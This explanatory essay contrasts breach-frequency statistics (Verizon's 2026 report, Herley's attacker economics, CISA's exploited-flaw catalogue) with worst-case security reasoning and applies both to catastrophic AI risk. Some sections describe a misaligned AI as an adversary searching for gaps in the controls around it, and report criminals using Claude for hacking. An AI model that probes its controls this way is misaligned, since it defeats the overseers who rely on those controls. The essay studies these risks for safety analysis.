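# Breach frequency statistics versus worst-case reasoning about catastrophic risk

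## What breach statistics count and what worst-case reasoning asks

Organisations that defend computer networks cannot guard everything equally well. Most set priorities through frequency-weighted security, which means looking at which methods attackers used in past breaches, how often they used them, and how much damage usually resulted. Worst-case reasoning instead judges a system by the most harmful outcome that an attacker or a failure could cause, even if nothing like it has happened yet. Cryptographers work this way, and so do many of the researchers who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

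The two approaches differ on what to conclude from the fact that nearly all recorded attacks use familiar methods. Even where attackers had AI help in writing malware, fewer than 2.5% of the cases in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecoms company, involved techniques with at most one known precedent. It is not obvious what such a figure implies about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The answer depends partly on how people compile these figures.

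### How a breach enters the record

Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms, cyber insurers and its own investigators. Analysts translate each case into a shared vocabulary called VERIS, which has fields for who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how. In VERIS, an incident is a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which investigators confirm that data reached an unauthorised party, so possible exposure does not count. Flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding is an incident but usually not a breach, because no data leaves.

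Other bodies define a breach differently. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* includes information that an agency has lost, so a laptop left on a train could count as a breach in one tally but not in another.

The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 31,000 incidents, more than 22,000 of which were breaches. To be included, a case normally needs at least seven recorded details across 34 fields and at least one known type of action, though confirmed breaches can qualify with less detail. Analysts leave out attacks on private individuals that caused no loss to an organisation. If they mark a field "unknown" for a case, they exclude that case from any percentage that depends on the field.

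They also try to identify the initial access vector, the attacker's way in. MITRE, a non-profit that publishes catalogues of attack techniques and software flaws, defines initial access as the techniques that give an adversary a first foothold in a network. Its list includes phishing emails, flaws in internet-facing software, infected USB sticks, and hardware that someone tampered with before delivery.

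Breach statistics depend heavily on the choice of categories. In Verizon's 2026 figures, attackers got in with stolen or guessed passwords in 13% of breaches, excluding staff errors and insider misuse, down from 22% the year before. But the 2026 analysis added a new category, pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to talk the victim into helping, often by phone. Verizon calculates that the password figure would have been 16% without this addition. Counting password abuse at any stage of the attack, not only at the start, gives 39%. The 13%, 16% and 39% figures all describe the same year, but each could reasonably lead a security manager to a different choice between better login protection and faster software updates.

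### From a count to a rate

Much of the misreading of breach statistics comes from forgetting what the count was divided by. Ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data for payment, featured in 48% of the breaches. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns that this does not mean any organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The figure is a share of recorded breaches, not of organisations. A case enters the dataset only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and the details reached a contributor and passed the quality filter, so blocked attacks and undiscovered thefts are missing.

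To turn the 48% into a yearly risk, a firm needs a second number:

chance of a recorded ransomware breach = chance of any recorded breach × share of recorded breaches that involve ransomware

If 2 in 100 firms in an industry suffer a recorded breach each year, a firm's annual chance of a recorded ransomware breach is 0.02 × 0.48, or about 1 in 100. The dataset supplies only the 0.48, which is the share of recorded breaches that involve ransomware. The 0.02 depends on how many firms were at risk and how well they defended themselves.

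A higher count doesn't necessarily mean that breaches have become more common. Verizon examined more breaches in 2026 than ever before, but it had also recruited more contributors and collected more cases in bulk from major public extortion and espionage campaigns. It acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented in the sample because cases are so easy to find. Its margin of error for breaches, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error and doesn't account for classified breaches, which rarely reach a contributor.

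Breach statistics also describe attackers as they were a year or more ago, which matters little when attackers' abilities change slowly. Computer Weekly pointed out that Verizon gathered its breach data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, the AI model that shook the security industry in 2026.

### New flaws, zero-days and new kinds of attack

The claim that attackers use "familiar methods" is ambiguous, because three different things can be new.

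MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a specific exploitable flaw in a specific product, from a weakness, which is the underlying condition that can produce such flaws in many products. New vulnerabilities turn up all the time, but most are new instances of old weaknesses.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. The *zero day attack* entry from NIST, the American standards agency, requires that the vulnerability was previously unknown. A flaw that the manufacturer knows about but has not yet fixed can therefore be a zero-day under Google's definition but arguably not under NIST's.

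An attack class is broader than either. It is a general way of breaking systems, such as memory corruption, in which the attacker makes a program read or write parts of memory it should not touch. New classes are much rarer than new flaws. Transient execution is one example. Modern processors save time by carrying out instructions they may later discard, and in 2018 researchers showed that an attacker can recover secrets from the traces this discarded work leaves behind. MITRE's *cwe videos* page describes four entries on the subject added to MITRE's list of weaknesses. Unlike a flaw in a single program, a discovery like this can expose a large share of the world's processors at once.

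The Google figures show how much depends on which sense one has in mind. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days in 2025. In all 90 cases the attackers got there before the patch. Yet about 35% were memory-safety errors, a problem programmers have known for decades, and many of the others came from equally well-worn mistakes such as failing to check what a user types into a form. So "attackers constantly find new holes" and "attackers rarely invent new kinds of attack" are both fair descriptions of the same year. (The 90 are only the ones somebody detected and disclosed. The group thinks its count for routers and other devices at the edge of a network is probably too low, because most of them cannot run the usual detection software.)

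This sorting does not measure the size of the loss. A familiar technique can do unprecedented damage if it works on a system that matters more than any previous target, and a new one may do very little. The fact that most attacks are familiar is good evidence about how the next intruder will get in, but weak evidence about how much an intruder could destroy.

### Looking for the failure that matters most

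People who reason from the worst case usually learned the habit from security work. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm and finding a card to mail to the company, which would then send the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address written on the card. The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail as well as how it is meant to work.

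Several engineers replied under the essay that they think about failure too. Pat Cahalan drew what seems the right distinction between engineers, who mostly study unintended failures such as floods and lightning, and security specialists, who study failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan added that accidental failures are often far more likely, which supports using frequency statistics.

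Intention matters so much because an attacker can seek out faults that chance would almost never trigger. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, compares writing secure software to "programming Satan's computer", where an enemy makes faults occur at the worst possible moment. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, illustrates the same point with numbers. It describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows roughly 10^2400 different inputs, of which 10^100 make it misbehave. If the program received a billion random inputs a second, it would not fail before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program does not choose at random, and may find one of the bad inputs quickly. A determined adversary is an attacker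 who keeps searching in this way and whom ordinary expense or effort does not stop.

MIRI also separates the security mindset from what it calls ordinary paranoia. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so they encrypt the file and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer can still reconstruct every password, and an intruder may trick it into doing so. Someone with the security mindset would rather not depend on the file staying secret. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can check a password against but cannot turn back into the password. A thief can still guess a weak password such as "password", but the system's safety now depends on one fewer assumption.

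Arguments about catastrophe often refer to weakest-link systems, which fail as soon as their least protected part fails, like a house with nine locked windows and one open one. They also refer to irreversible failures, after which nobody can repair the damage or correct the system and try again. Most breaches are not irreversible in this sense, because the company can fix the vulnerability and continue operating, even though the stolen data stays stolen.

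A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In arguments about catastrophe, a sufficiently capable misaligned AI takes the adversary's place and looks for gaps in the controls around it. Following the password example, MIRI advises designers to build an AI that halts after a set amount of self-improvement and waits for human approval, so that they don't have to guess how fast it might improve. Whether to always assume the worst about such a system is a separate question. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that there are several distinct reasons to do so and that people often confuse them.

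### Two risks with the same expected loss

The usual way to compare a common small harm with a rare large one is by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 1,000 losses every year | A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a single loss |
| Cost of each loss | $100,000 | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
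| Chance that a ten-year record contains it | Certain | About 1% |

By expected loss, A and B deserve the same attention. But an analyst who has only the past ten years of records would see 10,000 cases of A and have just under a 1% chance (1 − 0.999^10) of seeing even one case of B. An even chance of seeing B at least once would require almost 700 years of records.

The average in the file will also be wrong whether or not B has struck. The true expected loss from both risks together is $200 million a year. In about 99 cases out of 100, the analyst will find only A and report $100 million, half the true figure. In the remaining case, B has struck and the average is $10.1 billion a year, about fifty times too high. Counting A more carefully would not help, because the missing information is about B and has to come from outside the ten-year file.

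B at least has a price. A government or an insurer can argue about whether $100 billion is right, then multiply the loss by its probability. There is no agreed figure for human extinction, or for a permanent loss of human control over AI. One could multiply the value that governments place on a single life by eight billion, but many philosophers would say that this leaves out every later generation. If the loss is treated as infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can no longer rank one danger above another.

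There are three main positions on what to do about risks like B. Some specialists would weight defences by observed attacks, because those attacks keep happening. Others would plan for the worst case, arguing that a determined adversary needs to succeed only once. A third group would model the rare, severe losses directly, using heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few enormous events account for much of the total. They disagree on four questions: what a record without catastrophe proves, whether an adversary changes the odds, whether a single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe and would be irreversible, and which decision rule to follow when the probabilities are this uncertain.

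## The case for weighting defences by observed attacks

Defenders know about far more flaws than they have time to fix, and working on an attack nobody has tried leaves them less time for attacks that are already succeeding against others. Supporters of frequency-weighted security therefore argue that counting past attacks is the best available way to decide what to fix first.

Counts of past attacks are not enough to justify this approach. Those attacks might resemble each other by luck, or only seem to because nobody noticed the unusual ones. Supporters also need to explain why attackers keep to a few methods, and the best available explanation comes from the economics of crime.

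### What attackers did in 2025

Excluding staff errors and insider misuse, 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 dataset began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. Stolen or guessed passwords, previously the most common route, accounted for 13%. Both routes are old, and defenders have known for decades that they can counter them by updating software and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

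Even zero-days, which no victim could have patched in time, appear at a fairly steady rate. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Averaging the first two counts would have given a forecast of 89 for 2025. The closeness of that forecast is partly luck, but the yearly count has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. Google's analysts could link only nine of the 2025 cases to financially motivated criminals, fewer than they linked to either spyware companies or state espionage groups.

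However, the number of zero-days in a year doesn't measure how many victims there were, so a year with 78 could easily be worse than a year with 100. In one 2025 campaign, extortionists broke into Oracle's business software weeks before a patch was available, then emailed executives at numerous organisations claiming to hold their data.

AI could break this pattern by giving ordinary criminals unusual attack methods. Verizon tested this possibility using Anthropic's data on 793 people or groups who had misused its Claude models for hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched these users' requests to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. Verizon then counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each technique, assuming that a technique with few existing tools is rare in practice.

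The median was 55 existing examples, and the figure of under 2.5% for techniques with at most one precedent comes from the same comparison. Most users seem to have wanted help with routine work such as disguising files or removing traces of an intrusion, though the median user sought help with about 15 different techniques.

AI help may not always make an attack work better. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet its share of breaches has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not fool more employees, although they may fool more private individuals, whom its data do not cover.

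Anthropic could only sort requests into techniques that MITRE had already listed, so its rarity measure had no category for a wholly new one. The 2.5% figure is good evidence that attackers mostly ask AI for familiar techniques, but much weaker evidence about whether AI can invent new ones.

Verizon warned that, given the pace of AI progress, its assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". The press release issued with the report in May 2026, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, already described AI as speeding up attacks "from months to hours".

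Supporters of frequency weighting can accept the warning about speed and keep their position. If attackers use the same methods faster, defending against those methods becomes more urgent, but the order of priorities need not change. Verizon takes roughly this view. It advises companies to keep up with quicker attacks but sees no need yet to redesign their defences.

### How counts become priorities

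The clearest example of this policy is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up in 2021. Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the catalogue, a flaw qualifies only if there is reliable evidence that someone is actively using it against public or private organisations, however much harm it could do in theory. Federal agencies had to fix listed flaws by set dates and report their progress, although CISA did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in the catalogue by early December 2026.

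In June 2026, CISA told agencies in a new directive to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer work on lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). Deferral matters as much as speed because it frees staff for the urgent work. For the most serious flaws, agencies now have three calendar days to repair the equipment, disable it or take it off the internet. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reported that hackers' use of AI was part of the reason for the deadline.

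CISA acts on attacks before it can measure the damage. In October 2026, it gave federal agencies only until that Thursday to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

A flaw is either in the catalogue or not, whereas the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each published vulnerability, the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. EPSS is a statistical model trained on past exploitation and maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. If one flaw scores 0.6 and another 0.002, a team with time for a single repair would normally fix the first. But EPSS doesn't estimate the damage from a successful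 attack, which the user has to assess. If the second flaw is in the controls of a chemical plant, multiplying probability by loss could make it the higher priority.

Verizon ran a related forecast on about 1,000 vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue, using some 1.4 million daily observations over six years. For each day, analysts recorded how long ago someone had last exploited a flaw and whether anyone did so again within 30 days. The chance of renewed exploitation fell by about half after 30 days without activity, then halved again at 90 days and at around nine months. After a year it was about the same as for a flaw with no history of exploitation. So a company that has to choose should probably fix the most recently exploited flaws first.

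A flaw's age is a poor substitute for a record of observed attacks. Nearly half of the catalogued flaws with any recent activity came under attack almost every day, and four-fifths of those dated from before 2024. A team that fixed only the newest flaws would leave most of the frequently attacked ones open.

Statistics like these matter because organisations can't keep up with the flaws they need to fix. Verizon found that more than 13,000 organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median number of such flaws per organisation rose from 11 to 16. Each year, whatever the workload, defenders closed only 30% to 40% of cases within a week of detection, which Verizon suspects is close to a practical limit.

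The most persuasive evidence for the frequency-weighted position is that three-quarters of the flaws criminals are known to use remain at least partly unfixed. A company in that state has little reason to pay for protection against purely theoretical attacks.

A sensible company would still adjust the general figures to its own circumstances. In the appendix to Verizon's report, Martin-Vegue describes a hypothetical hospital which reads that phishing often leads to stolen passwords in its industry. The hospital has fallen for phishing twice in 18 months, and 28% of its staff click on simulated phishing emails. It concludes that its risk is above the baseline, adds stronger login checks and trains staff more often. Six months later the click rate is 8%. Real companies can use the same method, and it lets managers check whether their spending achieved anything.

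The catalogue lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so the first victims get no warning from it, a drawback its users rarely discuss. Some organisations patch earlier, but Verizon found that in 2025 only 12% of cases had been fixed before the flaw was listed. This is a tolerable way to learn about thefts of customer data, but it works only if there is a later chance to use the lesson.

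### Why most weak targets are never attacked

Most people neglect basic precautions, yet most of them get through the year without serious harm. This is hard to explain if attackers look for any weakness. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has built an economic model of why attackers don't search this widely.

Herley begins *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* with the standard textbook picture, in which Mallory wants something Alice is protecting and tries each attack on a list until one works or the list runs out. Alice must therefore block every attack. This may be right for a single Alice, but Herley was writing about two billion internet users. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users cannot have a persistent attacker of their own.

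The textbook picture also makes it impossible to set priorities. If Alice is safe only after blocking all 100 attacks on the list, then blocking 99 is worth no more than blocking none. Nobody really believes this, but Herley complains that security experts admit the picture is too strict without saying when to abandon it or what to use instead.

**The profit condition.** Herley replaces the tireless Mallory with one who wants to make money. This attacker will continue only if

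E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack, counting the failures, and C is the average cost. Suppose a fraud brings in $2,000 when it works, but works only once in 50 attempts. The average gain is $40. If each attempt takes $50 worth of effort, the attacker loses $10 a time and will eventually give up, even though one person in every 50 was easy prey.

An attacker also has to find victims and turn access into cash, and getting the cash is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer once they discover it. A thief with a stolen bank password therefore needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on by a route that the bank can't reverse. A thief can use a mule only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Herley argues that the supply of mules, more than the supply of passwords, limits this kind of theft. Even large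 operations can earn surprisingly little. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made its owners $2.7 million.

**Scalable and non-scalable attacks.** Herley next asks how the total cost C(N) grows with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds very little:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

Mass phishing emails and self-spreading viruses are scalable attacks. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets, C(N) ∝ N, because each target takes separate work. Examples include looking over someone's shoulder in a café and researching where a person went to school to answer the security question on their account.

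Scalable attacks reach everyone, so everyone needs a defence against them. But they are a minority of the possible types, and an attack on millions of people is hard to hide. Herley thinks that if defenders neglect any attacks, they should choose non-scalable ones.

An attacker who pays for each attempt can't profitably choose targets at random. They need visible clues, such as occupation or postcode, to identify people who will fall for the attack and yield more than it costs.

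Let *d* be the share of the population that is viable, and *T* the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to make a profit. When *d* is small, Herley derives from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, that the clues must satisfy

P(clues | viable) ÷ P(clues | not viable) ≥ T ÷ d

In Herley's example, 1 target in 10,000 is viable (d = 0.0001) and the attacker needs 1 success in 20 attempts (T = 0.05). T ÷ d is 500, so the clues must be 500 times more common among viable targets than among the others.

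It is easier to see why this is so demanding with a population of a million. Suppose half of the viable targets show the clue:

| | Viable | Not viable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| People who show the clue | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Share who show it | 50% | 0.095% | 0.1% |

An attacker who goes after all 1,000 people with the clue gets exactly 1 success in 20. To achieve this, the clue has to be absent from more than 99.9% of the unsuitable targets. (The ratio in the table is about 526. Herley's formula gives 500 because it uses an approximation for small probabilities.)

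Doctors with decades of data rarely do nearly as well. Herley cites a study in which mammograms came back positive for 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of women without it, a ratio of about 14. The attacker also has a chicken-and-egg problem, because they need many past victims to learn what viable targets look like.

The difficulty grows as viable targets become scarcer. A clue that makes success 90% likely when 1 person in 100 is viable makes it less than 1% likely when 1 in 100,000 is. (Herley's figure is 0.09%, but the approximation breaks down for probabilities as high as 90%. The full version of Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9%, which is still hopeless for the attacker.)

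Most weak targets escape attack because nobody can identify them cheaply enough to profit. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name would open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth. The paper concludes that a mass attacker's income depends on the combined precautions of the whole population, not on the weakest link, so careful users give some protection to careless ones.

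Another, more unusual defence under this model is for a bank to create fake accounts that look promising but contain nothing. If it added 950 decoys that showed the clue in the table, the attacker would have to try 1,950 accounts to find the same 50 victims. The success rate would drop from 1 in 20 to 1 in 39, and the attack would lose money even if real customers were no more careful than before.

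Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, found that an attacker who works on one target at a time needs victims whose wealth is easy to see and far above average. A large bank fits that description, so the model is much less reassuring for a bank than for the owner of an ordinary email account.

### Where the profit condition stops working

Herley says that the argument would fail if the attacker's expected gain were unbounded or the cost of an attack were zero. The condition E{G} − C > 0 would then always hold, so it would rule out no attacks and, as in the textbook picture, Alice couldn't neglect any defence.

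Herley thinks neither exception applies to ordinary crime. No theft has an infinite payoff, and if attacks were free, criminals would attack everyone continuously and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic. These are good arguments about people who want money, but Herley does not extend them to spies, saboteurs or others with different motives, and leaves for later research the question of whom such attackers would target.

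The profit condition can also loosen long before either extreme. When Herley wrote, bank passwords looked like the best thing to steal from consumers, and ransomware was just another possible strategy that worked best on people without good backups. Ransomware now features in almost half of the breaches in Verizon's data, and the median ransom is $139,875. Those victims are organisations, not the home users Herley mostly had in mind, and 69% of them refuse to pay. Still, extortion made it much easier to turn access into money, because the victim pays the attacker directly. The profit condition explains this change very well in hindsight, but a list of priorities based on the years before it would have missed it.

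AI could make the condition easier to meet by lowering the cost of attacks. US Secret Service staff, in another appendix to Verizon's report, warn that AI agents can pursue thousands or even millions of victims at once and adapt their tactics. If an agent can research a person's school and dog almost as cheaply as it can send an email, some attacks that Herley would have neglected become scalable. For that to happen, the cost per person only has to fall below the average gain.

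### Schneier's case against nightmare scenarios

Herley argues that defenders can safely ignore many possible attacks. Schneier, who popularised the security mindset, says that dwelling on the worst ones does harm. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), he recalls a conference panel where security leaders were asked for their nightmare scenarios and talked about attacks on the power grid and the financial system. Later that day, Schneier gave his own answer, "that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios".

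Schneier defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. The essay makes four objections:

1. It considers only half of a decision. Every precaution has costs and every risky activity has benefits, but the nightmare crowds them out.
2. It puts the burden of proof in an impossible place, because the person who wants to act must show that the disaster cannot happen. (Herley has made a related complaint, that no observation could ever refute the claim that a system is insecure.)
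3. It can justify opposite policies. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run short of electricity and fall into anarchy.
4. It rewards ignorance. The less people know about a danger, the more room they have to imagine it.

The third objection seems the most serious methodologically, because a rule that supports both building the power station and not building it can't guide the decision.

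The essay is about terrorism and airport security, where the worst cases were terrible but limited and governments had already spent heavily on precautions. Schneier's objection is also narrower than the title suggests: he objects to treating an unlikely disaster as certain. Someone who multiplies a 1 in 1,000 probability of disaster by the loss and compares the result with the cost of prevention has not made that mistake, even if they conclude that prevention is worth a great deal.

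Schneier instead argues that people who propose a change should have to justify it against the status quo. For AI, this doesn't obviously favour either side, because new safety rules are a change and so is the release of a much more capable system.

### From breach data to AI risk

Neither Verizon nor Herley draws a conclusion about AI catastrophe, and doing so would take more than the observation that most attacks are familiar. The argument below is about as strong as the evidence allows. Breach data and Herley's model support its first four premises, at least for profit-seeking crime, but the fifth and sixth are assumptions about AI that neither source tests.

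1. Nearly all recorded attackers use known methods, and so far this includes attackers with AI help.
2. They do so for a lasting reason: attacks cost money and effort, and most possible attacks don't repay it.
3. The mere existence of a weakness is therefore poor evidence that anyone will exploit it.
4. Defenders have too little time even for the flaws that attackers already use, so effort spent on hypothetical attacks leaves known ones open.
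5. Future AI systems, whether criminals direct them or they pursue goals of their own, will face costs and limits similar enough to those of past attackers for the same pattern to hold.
6. The record covers the kinds of harm that matter most, so that a danger missing from it is either improbable or small enough to deal with after it first appears.

The conclusion is that society should put most of its effort into the harms that AI has already been observed to cause or worsen, and should give little weight to an unprecedented AI catastrophe until signs of one begin to appear in the record.

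## The case for planning against the worst case

Worst-case planners can accept most of the argument for following breach data, but not its assumptions that future AI will face much the same limits as past attackers and that a serious danger will show up in the data in time. Their case starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one path into a system, so the defender has to close them all.

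### How separate efforts combine

The asymmetry holds in some systems but not others, depending on how the efforts of different defenders combine. Economists studied this question before security researchers did.

Economists traditionally assumed that a community's supply of a shared good, such as flood protection, is the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the supply equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when many people pursue a single prize that would benefit everyone.

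The economist Hal Varian applied these rules to computer systems. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the example of a walled city. The city's safety might depend on the total work that went into the wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n defenders, the protection F is:

- total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
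- weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The system is more likely to hold as F rises. Suppose three teams put in 9, 6 and 1 units of work, and their manager has 3 more to assign.

| | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (9, 6, 1) | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| Extra work goes to the strongest team (12, 6, 1) | 19 | 1 | 12 |
| Extra work goes to the weakest team (9, 6, 4) | 19 | 4 | 9 |

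In the weakest-link system, the manager gains nothing by helping the strongest team. Breach statistics could lead the manager to make this mistake if past attackers had always tried the strongest team's part of the system and nobody had yet tried the weakest team's.

Varian also looked at what happens as the number of contributors grows. A total-effort system becomes more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work cheap and will do a lot of it. A weakest-link system becomes less reliable, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work expensive and does little. (If all the contributors were identical, adding more would make no difference.)

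Even a small chance that each AI developer is careless is worrying if a single careless one could cause a catastrophe. If 20 developers each independently had a 95% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them were would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Varian ends with a short model of an attacker who works against the defender. Each side compares the cost of extra effort with the value of winning. If effort is cheap for the defender relative to what is at stake, and expensive for the attacker, the attacker gives up. If the comparison goes the other way, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible. An ordinary thief will often give up, as Herley would expect, but an intelligence agency may not, and neither may an AI system that can search cheaply for months. (The model is better as an intuition than as a proof. With the success curve that Varian assumes, the attacker's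 equation picks out the least profitable level of effort, not the most profitable.)

Many defences are layered, so an intruder has to succeed several times. A defender could hope to escape the weakest-link problem by adding more layers.

### Removing assumptions instead of adding locks

In his MIRI dialogue on ordinary paranoia, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that extra layers of security often protect much less than they seem to. Amber, a philanthropist in the dialogue, favours encrypting the password file and hiding the key. Coral, a security professional, asks why Amber would not hide seven keys in seven places.

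A thief's chances of finding each of seven keys on the same disk aren't independent. A thief who has found the file and the first key has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk, and can collect the other keys in the same way. The code that hides the keys may even contain the bug that exposes them. If the thief had an independent 1 in 10 chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be 1 in 10 million. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that a way to read the whole disk exists, no number of keys on that disk will bring the risk below 1 in 100.

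Coral is not against backup defences, but wants them to stand behind a main defence that should work without them. The dialogue calls the reasoning behind that main defence a safety-story, meaning an explanation of why the system is safe that rests on as few assumptions as possible. Each assumption should be a plain fact that someone can check. "Nobody can guess the password" does not qualify, because it only states what the designer hopes will happen. Coral replaces it with claims like these:

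- Every password is at least as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^50 possibilities, or about 1.1 quadrillion.
- The system rejects attempts that come less than a second apart.
- The attacker keeps trying for less than a month.
- The attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the attacker gets at most about 780 billion guesses, and the chance that any of them works is below 1 in 1,000. Critics can check each step of this reasoning. They might notice that a thief who copies the file of hashed passwords can make guesses on another computer, where the one-second limit doesn't apply. The designer then knows that the estimate also depends on protecting the file, and can fix the problem before anyone exploits it.

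Yudkowsky gives a real example of an assumption that looked harmless. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses ending in donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some of which included bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A manager ranking threats by past frequency would have had no reason to rank this one highly. Coral would stop relying on the assumption, for example by making sure that bounced emails do not contain the original message, without first estimating how likely someone was to register the domain.

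*Security Mindset*, an essay by a professional who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, offers similar evidence from ordinary security work. In annual tests for one organisation, the writer kept finding the same cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker type code into a web form and have it run in other people's browsers. Each year the client added a more complicated filter to block the latest example, and each year the writer got around it. The proper solution was to encode the text so that browsers would display it instead of running it.

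The writer still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because the software industry needed many examples of this flaw before people understood the right fix. The writer argues that AI researchers may not get as many, because the first real failure could kill everyone. The writer also acknowledges that, after years of work on eliminating whole classes of flaws, they had found solutions that worked at scale for only about 80% of vulnerabilities in web applications.

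Amber raises the frequency objection in the dialogue too. She says a user is much more likely to choose "password" as a password than an attacker is to carry out an exotic attack on the computer's memory, and asks whether defenders should concentrate on the more likely problem. Coral replies that they have to address both. That is good advice for an organisation that expects attacks by major governments, but it's little help to a team that has time to address only one.

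For AI, Yudkowsky recommends letting a system use only methods its operators have approved, instead of trying to list everything it must not do. He also argues that developers should never build a system that searches for ways to harm them and rely on the search to fail. Yet the dialogue has no finished safety-story for AI. Its best attempt is a claim that training will only ever produce networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers. Yudkowsky admits that this is still too close to stating the desired result. Advocates of the worst-case position therefore could not yet spell out the standard they want AI developers to meet.

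### Why strong search makes rare flaws common

Coral says the adversary matters less than optimisation, which is any process that searches through many possibilities and picks out extreme ones. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed this idea in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), using only elementary statistics.

Take a random number from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability p that it is greater than 4 is about 0.003%. (Garrabrant's figure is 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) Now take n such numbers and keep the largest. The probability that it is greater than 4 is

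1 − (1 − p)^n

| Numbers to choose from | Chance that the largest is above 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

Nothing in this example is malicious. The instruction to keep the largest number is enough to turn a freak result into the expected one.

Garrabrant's other example concerns small errors in a target. If you pick ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, the result will usually be close to 0 or close to 1, with similar chances of each. Moving the target to 0.501 hardly changes this, but it matters a great deal with thousands of numbers. Any number above 0.998 is further from 0.499 than 0 is, and 5,000 random numbers will almost certainly include one above 0.998, so the result will be very close to 1. With a target of 0.501, by the same reasoning, it will be very close to 0.

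Similarly, a slight mistake in an AI system's goal might make no visible difference while the system considers ten options, but reverse the outcome once it considers thousands. Tests on a weaker version would not reveal the problem. Garrabrant thinks ordinary scientific estimates are good enough for asteroids, plagues and global warming, but that AI requires greater precision because it involves strong optimisation. His aim is to understand AI systems about as well as engineers understand steam engines or rockets, which does not require certainty.

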